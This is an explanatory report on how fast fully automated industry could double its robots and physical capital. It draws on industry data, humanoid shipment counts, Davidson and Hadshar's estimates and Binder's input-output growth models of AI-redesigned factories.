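# How quickly robot production could accelerate as AI improves the design of factories and robots

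## What is a robot doubling time, and what is it today?

A robot doubling time is the time it takes for the number of robots in the world to double. Researchers use it to describe how fast industry might grow under full automation, when machines can do all the work of making more machines, including design, construction and repair. Today industrial growth depends on people, who assemble the robots, build the factories and run the power stations. Under full automation, a larger stock of machines could build the next batch without a larger workforce. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note shared for feedback. The speed of this explosion would depend on how long the first doublings take and how much shorter the later ones become as AI improves the design of robots and factories.

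### Growth rates and doubling times

Suppose a country has 1,000 robots and the number doubles every two years. It has 2,000 after two years, 4,000 after four and 32,000 after ten. This is steady exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time but adds more robots than the last. If the number grows at a continuous rate g per year, the doubling time is 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A two-year doubling time therefore means a g of about 0.35, which compounds to a 41% rise over a full year. Official statistics usually give this yearly rise instead of g. The doubling time is then 0.693 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a stock that grows 10% a year doubles in 0.693/ln(1.10), or about 7.3 years.

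Now suppose the first doubling again takes two years, but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before: 2 years, 1.6, 1.28 and so on. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take 8.9 years, compared with 20 under steady growth. Infinitely many doublings would take only ten years, at which point the number of robots would be infinite, so in any real economy the doubling times must stop shortening before then. This is called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size already reached.

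Which of the two patterns applies depends on whether robot technology improves. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if the technology stays constant, a given stock of machines makes new machines at a fixed pace, so the growth rate stays constant too, leaving aside resource shortages. If better designs make robots twice as easy to build, the same machines can build twice as many in the same time, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves.

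### Stock, output and the productive system

The robot stock is the number of robots in existence, and robot output is the number that factories make each year. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the stock of industrial robots and the number of new installations, which approximates output. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the stock rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million, while factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 11% more than the year before. At those rates, the stock would double in about eight years and yearly installations in a little under seven. The stock grew by only about 410,000 robots, so nearly 200,000 old ones must have dropped out of the count. If installations stayed at 600,000 a year, output would never double, but the stock would keep growing until retirements equalled installations.

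The stock of a new product can grow much faster. Makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If output had quadrupled every year until then, they would have built about 21,000 in total by the end of 2025, and the stock would double in another six months at the same pace.

Neither figure measures the whole productive system, which also includes the buildings, mines, steel mills, chip plants and power stations that robot production depends on (its physical capital). A carmaker that converts a plant to make robots can sharply raise a country's robot output without anyone adding a power station. Conversions like this can sustain a few doublings, but after that the rest of the system has to grow too. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one type of capital could limit the whole system's growth if it improves slowly and has no substitute.

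The main sources measure different things, so their doubling times are easy to compare wrongly. Davidson and Hadshar define the robot doubling time by the number of robots "and other types of physical actuators" (devices that turn energy into movement), but their estimate relies mostly on the monetary value of manufacturing capital. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, counts yearly output instead. It assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories, and mostly sets aside robots that build robots. A six-month doubling in its data describes sales of a new product and is not evidence that machines can reproduce themselves in six months.

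The IFR's statistics follow the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves in three or more axes. That definition includes a welding arm but excludes most of the equipment in a factory. The self-reproducing system in an industrial explosion is much broader. Davidson and Hadshar think it unlikely that an individual robot will copy itself. They picture a set of factories full of different machines, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which together can reproduce the whole set. Many of the early machines may be humanoid, because people designed most existing equipment for human hands and height. Later designs could drop that constraint, and Davidson and Hadshar expect large efficiency gains when that happens.

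### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to begin later than the rapid improvement of AI software, and to be slower at first. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, data on them is expensive to gather, and factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train. They divide the growth into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, through which an AI system follows what they do and gives them advice on the spot. It could also rework the processes of a whole factory, or coordinate many crews on one building site. Since this needs only better thinking and no better robots, it could come early. The note puts the possible gain in physical output at about tenfold, from three factors:

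- Individual workers become about 2 times as productive. Studies of output within firms find the very best workers 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average.
- Better-run organisations give about 3 times the output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- The number of manual workers grows about 2 times, as people whose office work AI has taken over move to physical jobs.

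These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. The figure is generous for at least two reasons. Multiplying the first two factors probably double-counts some gains, because top firms are ahead partly due to better workers and equipment. And doubling the number of workers doubles output only if they have enough tools, floor space and materials. Even a full tenfold gain is only a little over three doublings, after which human labour reaches its limits. There is no feedback loop yet, because more output does not produce more workers.

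In the second stage, factories become fully autonomous, so robots can build more robots without human labor. Davidson and Hadshar expect a gradual transition, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest relative advantage until robots do all of them better, though people may choose not to go that far. Manufacturers might at first use autonomous robots mainly to make more robots, since that would be the most profitable use. From this stage on, there is a robot doubling time in the full sense, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling would take around a year with today's physical technology.

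The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings might eventually take days or weeks, because small things are quicker to build. Bacteria multiply faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in more material per unit of mass. This stage is by far the most speculative, since the case for it rests on an analogy with organisms and on general engineering principles, while estimates for the second stage can at least start from data on existing factories.

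### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, the world has hardly entered the first of these stages. Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output for five kinds of robot and calculated doubling times from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
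| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the humanoid figure, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Current demand is therefore a poor guide to how many a factory owner would order. They still give the trend some weight, because makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines and could invest more. But they put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection, security and surveillance, and whose Chinese makers now offer entry-level models for about $1,600.

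Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same number as Epoch AI. Two other market-research firms differ. IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000, while Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) reports Omdia's count as roughly 13,000. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted only about 7,000 in its first humanoid tally, which excludes consumer and military machines, according to Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The IFR's own announcement, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes the 7,000 as full-size robots above 140 cm, which leaves out some of the best-selling models because they are small.

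Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 still differ, but three of them imply similar doubling times of about five to six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about six months. IDC counted close to 25,000, up 432%, which implies five months, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A third count, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), rose from 5,100 to about 19,100, which implies a little over six months. A Chinese industry committee claimed a much higher total, over 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

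Growth may have slowed since then. Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, up from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026). Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, the doubling time was closer to eight months, but one quarter is not much evidence and sales may be seasonal. Forecasters expect slower growth through 2030. IDC's prediction of 510,000 humanoids in 2030 implies that output will double about once a year from its 2025 count. Bank of America's estimates, quoted by Reuters, are 90,000 for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030, which implies slightly slower growth than IDC's prediction. The bank's 2026 estimate already looks high, given that Counterpoint counted 38,000 in the first nine months.

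Most humanoid robots are still bought for uses other than factory and warehouse work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, or about 4,000 robots combined. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants.

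The makers' own statements are consistent with this fast growth from almost nothing. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ships the most humanoids, said its cumulative production had reached 20,000 by September 2026. It shipped 9,700 in the first half of that year. Its rival Unitree reported revenue up 56% for the first nine months. At that rate revenue doubles in about 19 months, much more slowly than the industry's humanoid shipments. The comparison is loose because Unitree also sells quadrupeds, but unit sales do grow faster than revenue when prices fall or cheaper models gain ground.

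Industrial robots are better evidence of how fast working factories take on machines, and their doubling times are long. Davidson and Hadshar put the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years. The IFR reports that the 2025 stock was more than double that of seven years earlier, which means average growth of over 10% a year. Growth in 2025 was 9%, a little below that average. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies a doubling time of ten years for output over that period.

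The world total also combines fast growth in China with almost none elsewhere. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, a rate that would double installations in under four years. Since the world installed 542,000 in 2024, these figures imply that installations outside China barely changed, at around 250,000 in both years. Installations rose in the United States and India, but by only about half as much as they fell in Japan and Germany. Growth outside China was limited mostly by demand, because a factory run by people buys a robotic arm when it is cheaper than the alternatives for a particular job. That demand can change. Denain and Rivière note that China's expansion set off a new wave of growth in robotic arms in the 2010s after a long plateau. Governments at war have increased the output of other complex machines much faster than that.

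## How fast could automated factories double with today's designs?

With today's designs, fully automated industry could probably double its physical capital in one to two years, once it had shifted towards making machines. Estimates start from the output of existing factories and the cost of building them. They mostly hold physical technology fixed and change only who does the work, so they provide a baseline for judging any later gains from better designs.

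### What manufacturers produce and what they own

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought gives two rough estimates of how long the first doubling would take. One compares the value US manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their capital. A factory worth $1 billion would take one year to produce its own value in new equipment if it made $1 billion of equipment a year, and two years if it made half as much.

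Davidson and Hadshar measure production by value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. They put manufacturers' value added at $2.6 billion in 2022 and their capital at $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. Official data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, list value added of $2.668 trillion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the government's capital statistics, lists a capital stock of $5.464 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to value added, which is about two years. Their summary table also mistakenly shows output divided by capital, though they calculate the ratio correctly.

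NIST (2024), the US government's measurement institute, divides the 2022 stock of this capital into structures (34.9%), equipment (31.8%) and intellectual property (33.3%), which includes software and the results of research. A second factory can use the same designs as the first, so intellectual property doesn't have to double. Without it, the stock is about $3.6 trillion and the ratio falls to 1.4 years.

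The ratio also leaves out compounding, as if all the new equipment stood idle until the doubling was complete. If it went to work at once, the doubling time would be 0.693 times the ratio, or slightly under a year. But some production has to replace what wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%, according to Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Replacing that would take roughly $0.3 trillion of output a year, which would bring the doubling time back to just over a year.

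Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure by a different method. They note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, though builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones in less. They also note that the ratio leaves out human labour, very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. They suggest that having very capable AI run the machines might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that it would be "roughly 1 year or less". Most of the reduction from two years comes from that factor of two to four, which is a judgement about AI systems that don't exist yet.

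A more basic problem is that manufacturing is only part of the system that has to double. Much of its value added comes from food, medicine and fuel, and a pharmaceutical plant can't be switched to making machine tools. Manufacturers also depend on mines, railways and power stations, whose capital isn't included in the $5.4 trillion. NIST estimates that other industries contributed almost $2 trillion to the value of US manufactured goods in 2022. If those suppliers need more capital per dollar of output than manufacturers do, as power companies certainly do, then the ratio for manufacturing alone understates how long doubling would take.

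### How long a robot takes to earn its cost

The other estimate in the note starts from a single humanoid robot. Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that can do any physical task as well as a person, cost the same as today's robots, and have enough AI to control them. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it earns that back in five months.

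They consider this too short, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. A manufacturer can spread the cost of a building over ten years of production, for example. But if the number of factories has to double every year, the price of each year's robots must cover a whole new set of factories, and the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. With a two-year doubling time, it is five times as high.

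The effect depends on how much of the $100,000 pays for the factory. Suppose it is $20,000. If the doubling time is T years, this part rises to $20,000 × 10/T, so the total cost of a robot is $80,000 + $200,000/T. The robot earns $240,000 a year, and T has to equal the time it takes to earn that total:

T = (80,000 + 200,000/T) / 240,000

The solution is about 1.1 years. If factories account for half the original cost, T is about 1.6 years, and even if they account for all of it, T is only about two years. These estimates agree with Davidson and Hadshar's own corrected range of one to two years.

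Building factories faster also costs more. New factories usually take a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect the extra cost to be very large at that pace but small at a two-year doubling time. They then suggest that AI could halve the cost of a robot if half of that cost currently pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management. This brings their estimated doubling time back to about a year or less, but they give this method less weight than the one based on manufacturing capital.

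A robot's earnings are a poor guide to how fast an economy can double. The $40,000 wage comes from an economy in which workers are scarce, and a robot added to a factory with no spare tools or floor space would produce much less. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, 8,760 hours a year. The robot earns back its price in six weeks, but he finds that the whole economy would need about a year to double, because most of what it has to build is machinery and buildings.

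Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of about one year in their main text and summary table, but the appendix with their calculations ends on "a few years, rather than months or decades". Just before that, they give reasons to expect a fairly short doubling time, namely that people would help the robots at first and manufacturers could convert existing factories. One to two years summarizes their arithmetic better than either of those estimates.

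### Following the whole supply chain

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses a method that includes the mines, power stations and other suppliers that a ratio for manufacturing leaves out. It relies on input-output tables, official statistics that show what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the approach in the 1930s. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

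The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. This is the self-reproduction rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate. A made-up economy with two industries, a steel mill and a machine shop, is enough to show how it works. Both use the same kind of machine:

- In the mill, one machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year.
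- In the shop, one machine makes one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Every machine in the shop needs one in the mill to keep it supplied with steel. If the economy has 100 machines, split evenly, it makes 50 new ones a year. Ten replace worn-out machines and the other 40 add to the stock. The self-reproduction rate is therefore 0.4 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.4, or 1.7 years. Any other split is slower. With 80 machines in the shop and 20 in the mill, there would be enough steel for only 20 new machines, and the stock would grow by 10.

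The growth rate in this example also depends on how many hours the machines run and whether they need robots to operate them. If every machine ran twice as many hours without wearing out faster, the economy would make 100 new machines a year. It would add 90 after replacements, which would more than double the growth rate. If instead the machines ran their original hours but each needed a robot that took a quarter as much steel and machine time to make as the machine, the economy could make only 40 machines with robots a year. The growth rate would then fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

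With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a set of equations, one for each product:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output. The matrix A gives the materials used up per unit of output, D the equipment needed to replace what wears out, and B the stock of equipment each industry must have. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of production after materials and replacements, and the right side is the new equipment required for growth at rate g. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, there is a single largest g that some mix of industries can sustain.

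Binder solves these equations with US tables for 2017 that cover 398 sectors. He adds highways, water systems and public power plants to the machines and buildings that private firms own, which raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. But the capital statistics cover only about 70 broad industries, so a maker of precision machine tools gets the same ratio of capital to output as machinery makers in general. The tables also record values in dollars, which only approximately track physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours.

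### Growth rates with free and priced labour

Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace it. He calculates the rate under both assumptions for four ways of running the plants. One of these, "emergency", means staffing them around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, but with realistic stops for maintenance. He expects an automated economy to fall between this and running every plant nonstop.

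| How plants run | Free labour | Priced labour | Labour at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 a year (1.1 years to double) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

These rates hold if equipment wears out with age, regardless of how many hours it runs. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the nonstop rate about 0.09 lower.

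To price labour, Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, since it runs almost nonstop, and that a $425,000 AI server replaces about 130. At these prices, replacing labour lowers the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. The server figure is very uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. The tenfold case covers only a small part of this range.

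Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years, a 70% increase that is large when estimating the length of the first doublings. Binder writes in his later article that such an increase in cost wouldn't affect growth significantly, but that is true only in the sense that growth would still be very fast by today's standards.

He then makes two more adjustments, which lower the emergency rate of 0.79. Doubling the capital that mining needs per unit of output, to allow for poorer deposits and a move away from fossil fuels, lowers it to 0.70. Allowing for delays before new buildings and equipment start work lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Running plants every hour of the week would give 0.95, or a doubling time of about nine months, and today's operating hours would give 0.45, or a year and a half. As a check on the delays,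 a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each sector its own delay. Without the extra mining capital, this gives a rate of 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.63 from a cruder version with one delay for buildings and another for equipment.

The figure of 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large, only two doublings, would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Metals are a much smaller problem, since he finds that poorer ores alone would lower growth by only about 0.02. When he models a fully electric economy directly, at the costs projected for 2030, the emergency rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Those rates imply doubling times of about 1.4 and 1.5 years before any delays. Both rates are well below the 0.70 he gets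 by doubling mining costs, although he intends that adjustment to cover the change of energy source too.

The method gives similar results for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, which doesn't include China, using today's operating hours and coarser tables with 45 sectors. He excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems in their data. Results for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54, which matches the US figure in these tables.

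Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year and Binder's similar estimate aren't independent, which limits how far they confirm each other. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of output and capital. Binder builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates also use the same government's capital statistics. The newer method removes some of the cruder assumptions and still gives an answer near a year.

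Trammell and Korinek, who use more abstract economic models, also find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that investing more now would be of little use, because there would be no workers for the extra factories. Much depends on whether automation is complete, though Binder thinks a few tasks that still needed people would do little to limit growth at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that work, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, but it assumes people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move to them.

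### Why the first doubling would take longer

All of these growth rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes far too few capital goods, as Binder's comparison of the US economy with the fastest-growing mix shows:

| Sector | Share of output today | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
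| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together these sectors would grow from about 10% of output to 62%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4%. The shares use current prices, which would change a lot, so they are only a rough guide to physical quantities.

Binder models the change with a simplified table of 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides what each sector should produce and where to add capacity, while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Over a long enough period, the fastest way to get any final product is to build up the machine-making industries first and switch to that product later. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a long drive, where it's worth taking a detour to reach the motorway.

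Electricity is a useful measure of progress in this model because every industry needs it. It is also slow to expand, because power generation is already a large industry and takes a lot of capital, whereas machinery and metals start out small and can double within months. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two.

Each doubling takes less time than the last, even when new capital starts work immediately. If plants ran around the clock, the first three doublings of energy output would take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. With plants running as they do today, they would take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. Realistic building delays lengthen the first round-the-clock doubling from 2.4 years to about four. In every case, the doubling time falls towards a limit set by the self-reproduction rate.

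Doubling times get shorter in these runs, even though no design improves in any of them, because a small, fast-growing part of the economy gradually becomes most of it. Suppose that automated industry starts at 5% of the size of the rest of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest doesn't grow. The whole economy would take 4.5 years to double, then 1.5 years to double again, then 1.2.

For several years, this would look just like the start of hyperbolic growth. Someone watching the economy's energy output could easily conclude that AI was improving factories very quickly, when the economy was only changing its mix of industries. To tell the two apart, they would have to look within the automated sector, for instance at how much steel, energy and machine time each new machine takes to make.

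The number of robots would be an even worse guide, because Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That takes many doublings, while electricity generation doubles only once or twice. Converting existing plants speeds up robot production much more than energy production. When Binder lets his planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment for reuse, energy output doubles at most a few months sooner, because most existing capital is either already used for things people need or, like housing, of little value to a factory.

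The four-year estimate could be too short, because the planner makes no mistakes and every sector has working automation from the first day. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity and learn to use the new machines. The estimate could also be too long, because investors might have begun expanding machine production long before automation was complete, so the economy would start with a better mix than it had in 2017.

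### Earlier designs for factories that copy themselves

Engineers were designing self-reproducing factories long before anyone applied input-output tables to the question. A 1980 NASA summer study considered one for the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", as Freitas (1981) describes. The design had a replication time of one year. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a large array of solar cells on Earth, tended by a colony of specialised machines called auxons. The colony would use only sunlight, air and dirt to extend the array and build more machines. The two worked out the industrial processes and chemical reactions in their spare time, according to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*.

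*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) estimates that the auxons would each weigh about 20 kg and take roughly four and a half months to replicate, while a 443-ton self-replicating space probe would take almost 54 years. Nobody has built any of these machines, and the estimated times vary greatly with the design. The lunar factory's one-year estimate is therefore weak support for Binder's estimate, though the early studies did identify a problem that any such system has to solve.

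The problem is closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. By Freitas and Merkle's test, a factory can fully replicate itself only if it can make every component of the factory and its machines. They know of no fundamental reason why a system of machines couldn't reach 100%, but even a small gap becomes important when the system keeps doubling. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95% of its own mass and has to import the other 5 tons, perhaps computer chips and precision bearings. Ten doublings would add 1,023 factories and require more than 5,000 tons of imports. From then on, the factories could double only as fast as the supply of those parts.

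A whole economy has a great advantage over a compact seed because it already contains the specialised plants that make the difficult parts. The world economy has complete closure, since it made everything in it, but a single country usually doesn't. The United States imported about 20.6% of its intermediate goods in 2022, according to NIST. Binder treats the country as a closed economy, which assumes that it could make those goods at home with about as much capital as its existing industries use. In an industrial explosion, the United States would have to build that missing capacity or keep buying from countries whose factories might be growing more slowly.

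## What could AI redesign in factories and robots?

Binder's central estimate is that the doubling time of automated factories could fall from one or two years to between four and eight months (a self-reproduction rate of 1 to 2 a year) if they stopped using methods designed for people. He argues that today's methods suit robots poorly because manufacturers built them around human workers on human wages. The change requires no new science, since he looks for savings among methods that already exist or once existed.

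He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which means a doubling time of about 12 months. This rate is for 2017 methods, with a separate delay for each sector. The delays assume that builders match the fastest projects on record and never wait for a permit.

### Removing what only people need

A mining company buys lunch for its workers, rents offices for its managers, drives trucks with cabs and runs a payroll department. Without human workers, it could stop paying for all of this. Binder used the input-output tables to separate purchases that exist only for people from those that production needs anyway. He removed offices, shops and hotels but kept warehouses. He also cut the cost of factories and vehicles by 10% each, a rough guess at the share spent on features for people, such as bathrooms, locker rooms and car parks in factories, and cabs and dashboards in vehicles.

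These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 and shorten the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Offices, owned or rented, account for the largest savings, followed by management and administrative services. Binder is more confident in this change than in any of the others, and a fully automated steel industry would seem to have little need for office blocks. Legal, accounting and consulting services are harder to judge. Firms buy them partly to manage staff, but an AI-run firm would still have to audit its accounts and decide where to invest. The savings would also arrive gradually, because the economy gains from not building new offices, not from emptying existing ones.

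### Bringing average plants closer to the best

In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 40–50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. AI might narrow this gap by managing every plant as well as the best ones and replacing outdated equipment. Binder thinks it could close only about a third of the gap, the part that reflects management, research, information technology and workers' education. He attributes the rest to pricing, location and errors in the data. Closing a third of the gap would raise the average factory's output by about 12%, and he assumes 10% for other industries.

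This is far less than the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run organisations when AI directs human workers. They compare with top firms without excluding the advantages that other firms can't copy.

Even the 12% overstates the effect on growth. Binder assumes that half the gain comes from saving labour, which is worth little once robots work for a fraction of a human wage. The other half saves materials and equipment as well as labour, and accounts for most of the modest increase in growth. No study has directly measured this split, so he also tests the extremes.

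### Building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

Firms buy durable machines today because borrowing is cheap. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and wears out at 5% a year, while a flimsier one does the same work for $80,000 but wears out at 8% a year. The yearly cost of owning either machine is its price times the sum of its wear rate and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. If that return is 5%, the durable machine costs $10,000 a year and the flimsy one $10,400. If the return is 70%, as it might be in an economy that doubles every year, the durable machine costs $75,000 a year and the flimsy one $62,400.

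Such an economy would become a billion times larger over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of it for almost all of that time. It makes more sense to build machines cheaply and replace them often.

The savings have limits, because a foundation must still carry its load, a cable must carry its current and a furnace lining must withstand heat. If designers achieved the most that Binder thinks they could for each type of equipment, this change alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85. About half of the gain comes from factory halls and other non-residential buildings, and much of the rest comes from vehicles and machinery. Computers could become much less durable, but this would add less than 0.005 to the growth rate because they are such a small part of the total.

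These limits come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For each type of equipment, Claude listed the main components and judged which ones designers could make lighter or simpler. No tests on real equipment support the figures, and Binder isn't sure builders could reach them. In a more cautious version of his estimate, all equipment becomes only 10% cheaper.

### Using more labour and less machinery

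Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker at about 8% of the current wage. At that price, many robots with simple tools may be a better choice than one expensive machine that saves labour. Economists measure how easily a firm can make this switch with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, machinery per unit of labour changes as follows:

new level = old level × (new relative price of labour / old relative price of labour)^σ

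If the cost of labour relative to the cost of using machinery fell to 8% of today's level and σ were 0.5, firms would use 28% as much machinery per unit of labour as they do today. If σ were zero, firms would change nothing, because each machine would need a fixed number of workers. In Binder's central case, half of all sectors cut their buildings and machinery per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double their use of robots and computers.

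Economists have estimated σ from small changes in wages, so applying it to a 92% fall is a long extrapolation. Twenty extra robots can do the job of a conveyor belt but not of a blast furnace. Robots and chips also take time to build and deliver, which cancels part of the benefit.

All four changes together raise the growth rate to 1.28, or to 1.41 with the most optimistic figures for cheaper equipment. The economy would then double in six to six and a half months.

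### Why better technology can lengthen a doubling

Binder used US input-output tables, published since 1947, to calculate how the self-reproduction rate has changed. Assuming free labour in every year, the rate more than halved between 1947 and 2017, so 2017 industry would take more than twice as long to double as 1947 industry. The fall remains when he removes offices and other costs of human presence from every year's table.

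Technology improved greatly over those seven decades, but mostly in ways that saved labour by adding machinery. Suppose an old plant uses 10 machines and 50 workers to make 10 machines a year, while a modern plant makes the same number with 20 machines and 5 workers. A firm that pays wages will choose the modern plant, since 10 extra machines save it 45 salaries. Once robots make labour almost free, the old plant is better because it grows faster. Its stock of machines can grow by 100% a year, before wear, compared with 50% for the modern plant, which therefore takes twice as long to double despite producing ten times as much per worker.

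DeLong and Summers (1992) argued that technological change requires capital, as when steam power needed steam engines and textile factories needed power looms. They concluded that overall productivity can't rise unless capital intensity does. Binder's result is more specific, because doubling production depends on the capital needed per unit of output, which can fall even while capital per worker rises.

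The economists Jones and Tonetti look at the same history and find that the productivity of capital in individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true. Each machine became better at its own task, but firms also gave machines many tasks that people used to do, so the amount of machinery per unit of output could still rise.

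If so, the decline since 1947 is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation. Machines would then have no more human tasks to take over, so better machines would reduce the capital needed per unit of output and shorten the doubling time. Until then, rising output per worker isn't evidence that factories can copy themselves faster. An AI system that designs factories for today's wages might even lengthen their doubling time, because it would recommend more machinery wherever that saved enough labour.

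The same reasoning suggests that countries with more labour-intensive industry could grow faster after automation. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects this to be true of China, but he couldn't find reliable Chinese data.

### Reviving older methods

Since old methods need less capital, an automated economy might return to some of them. Binder tests this by imagining each year's economy as an island with its own methods. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but not construction or business services, which have changed too much to compare.

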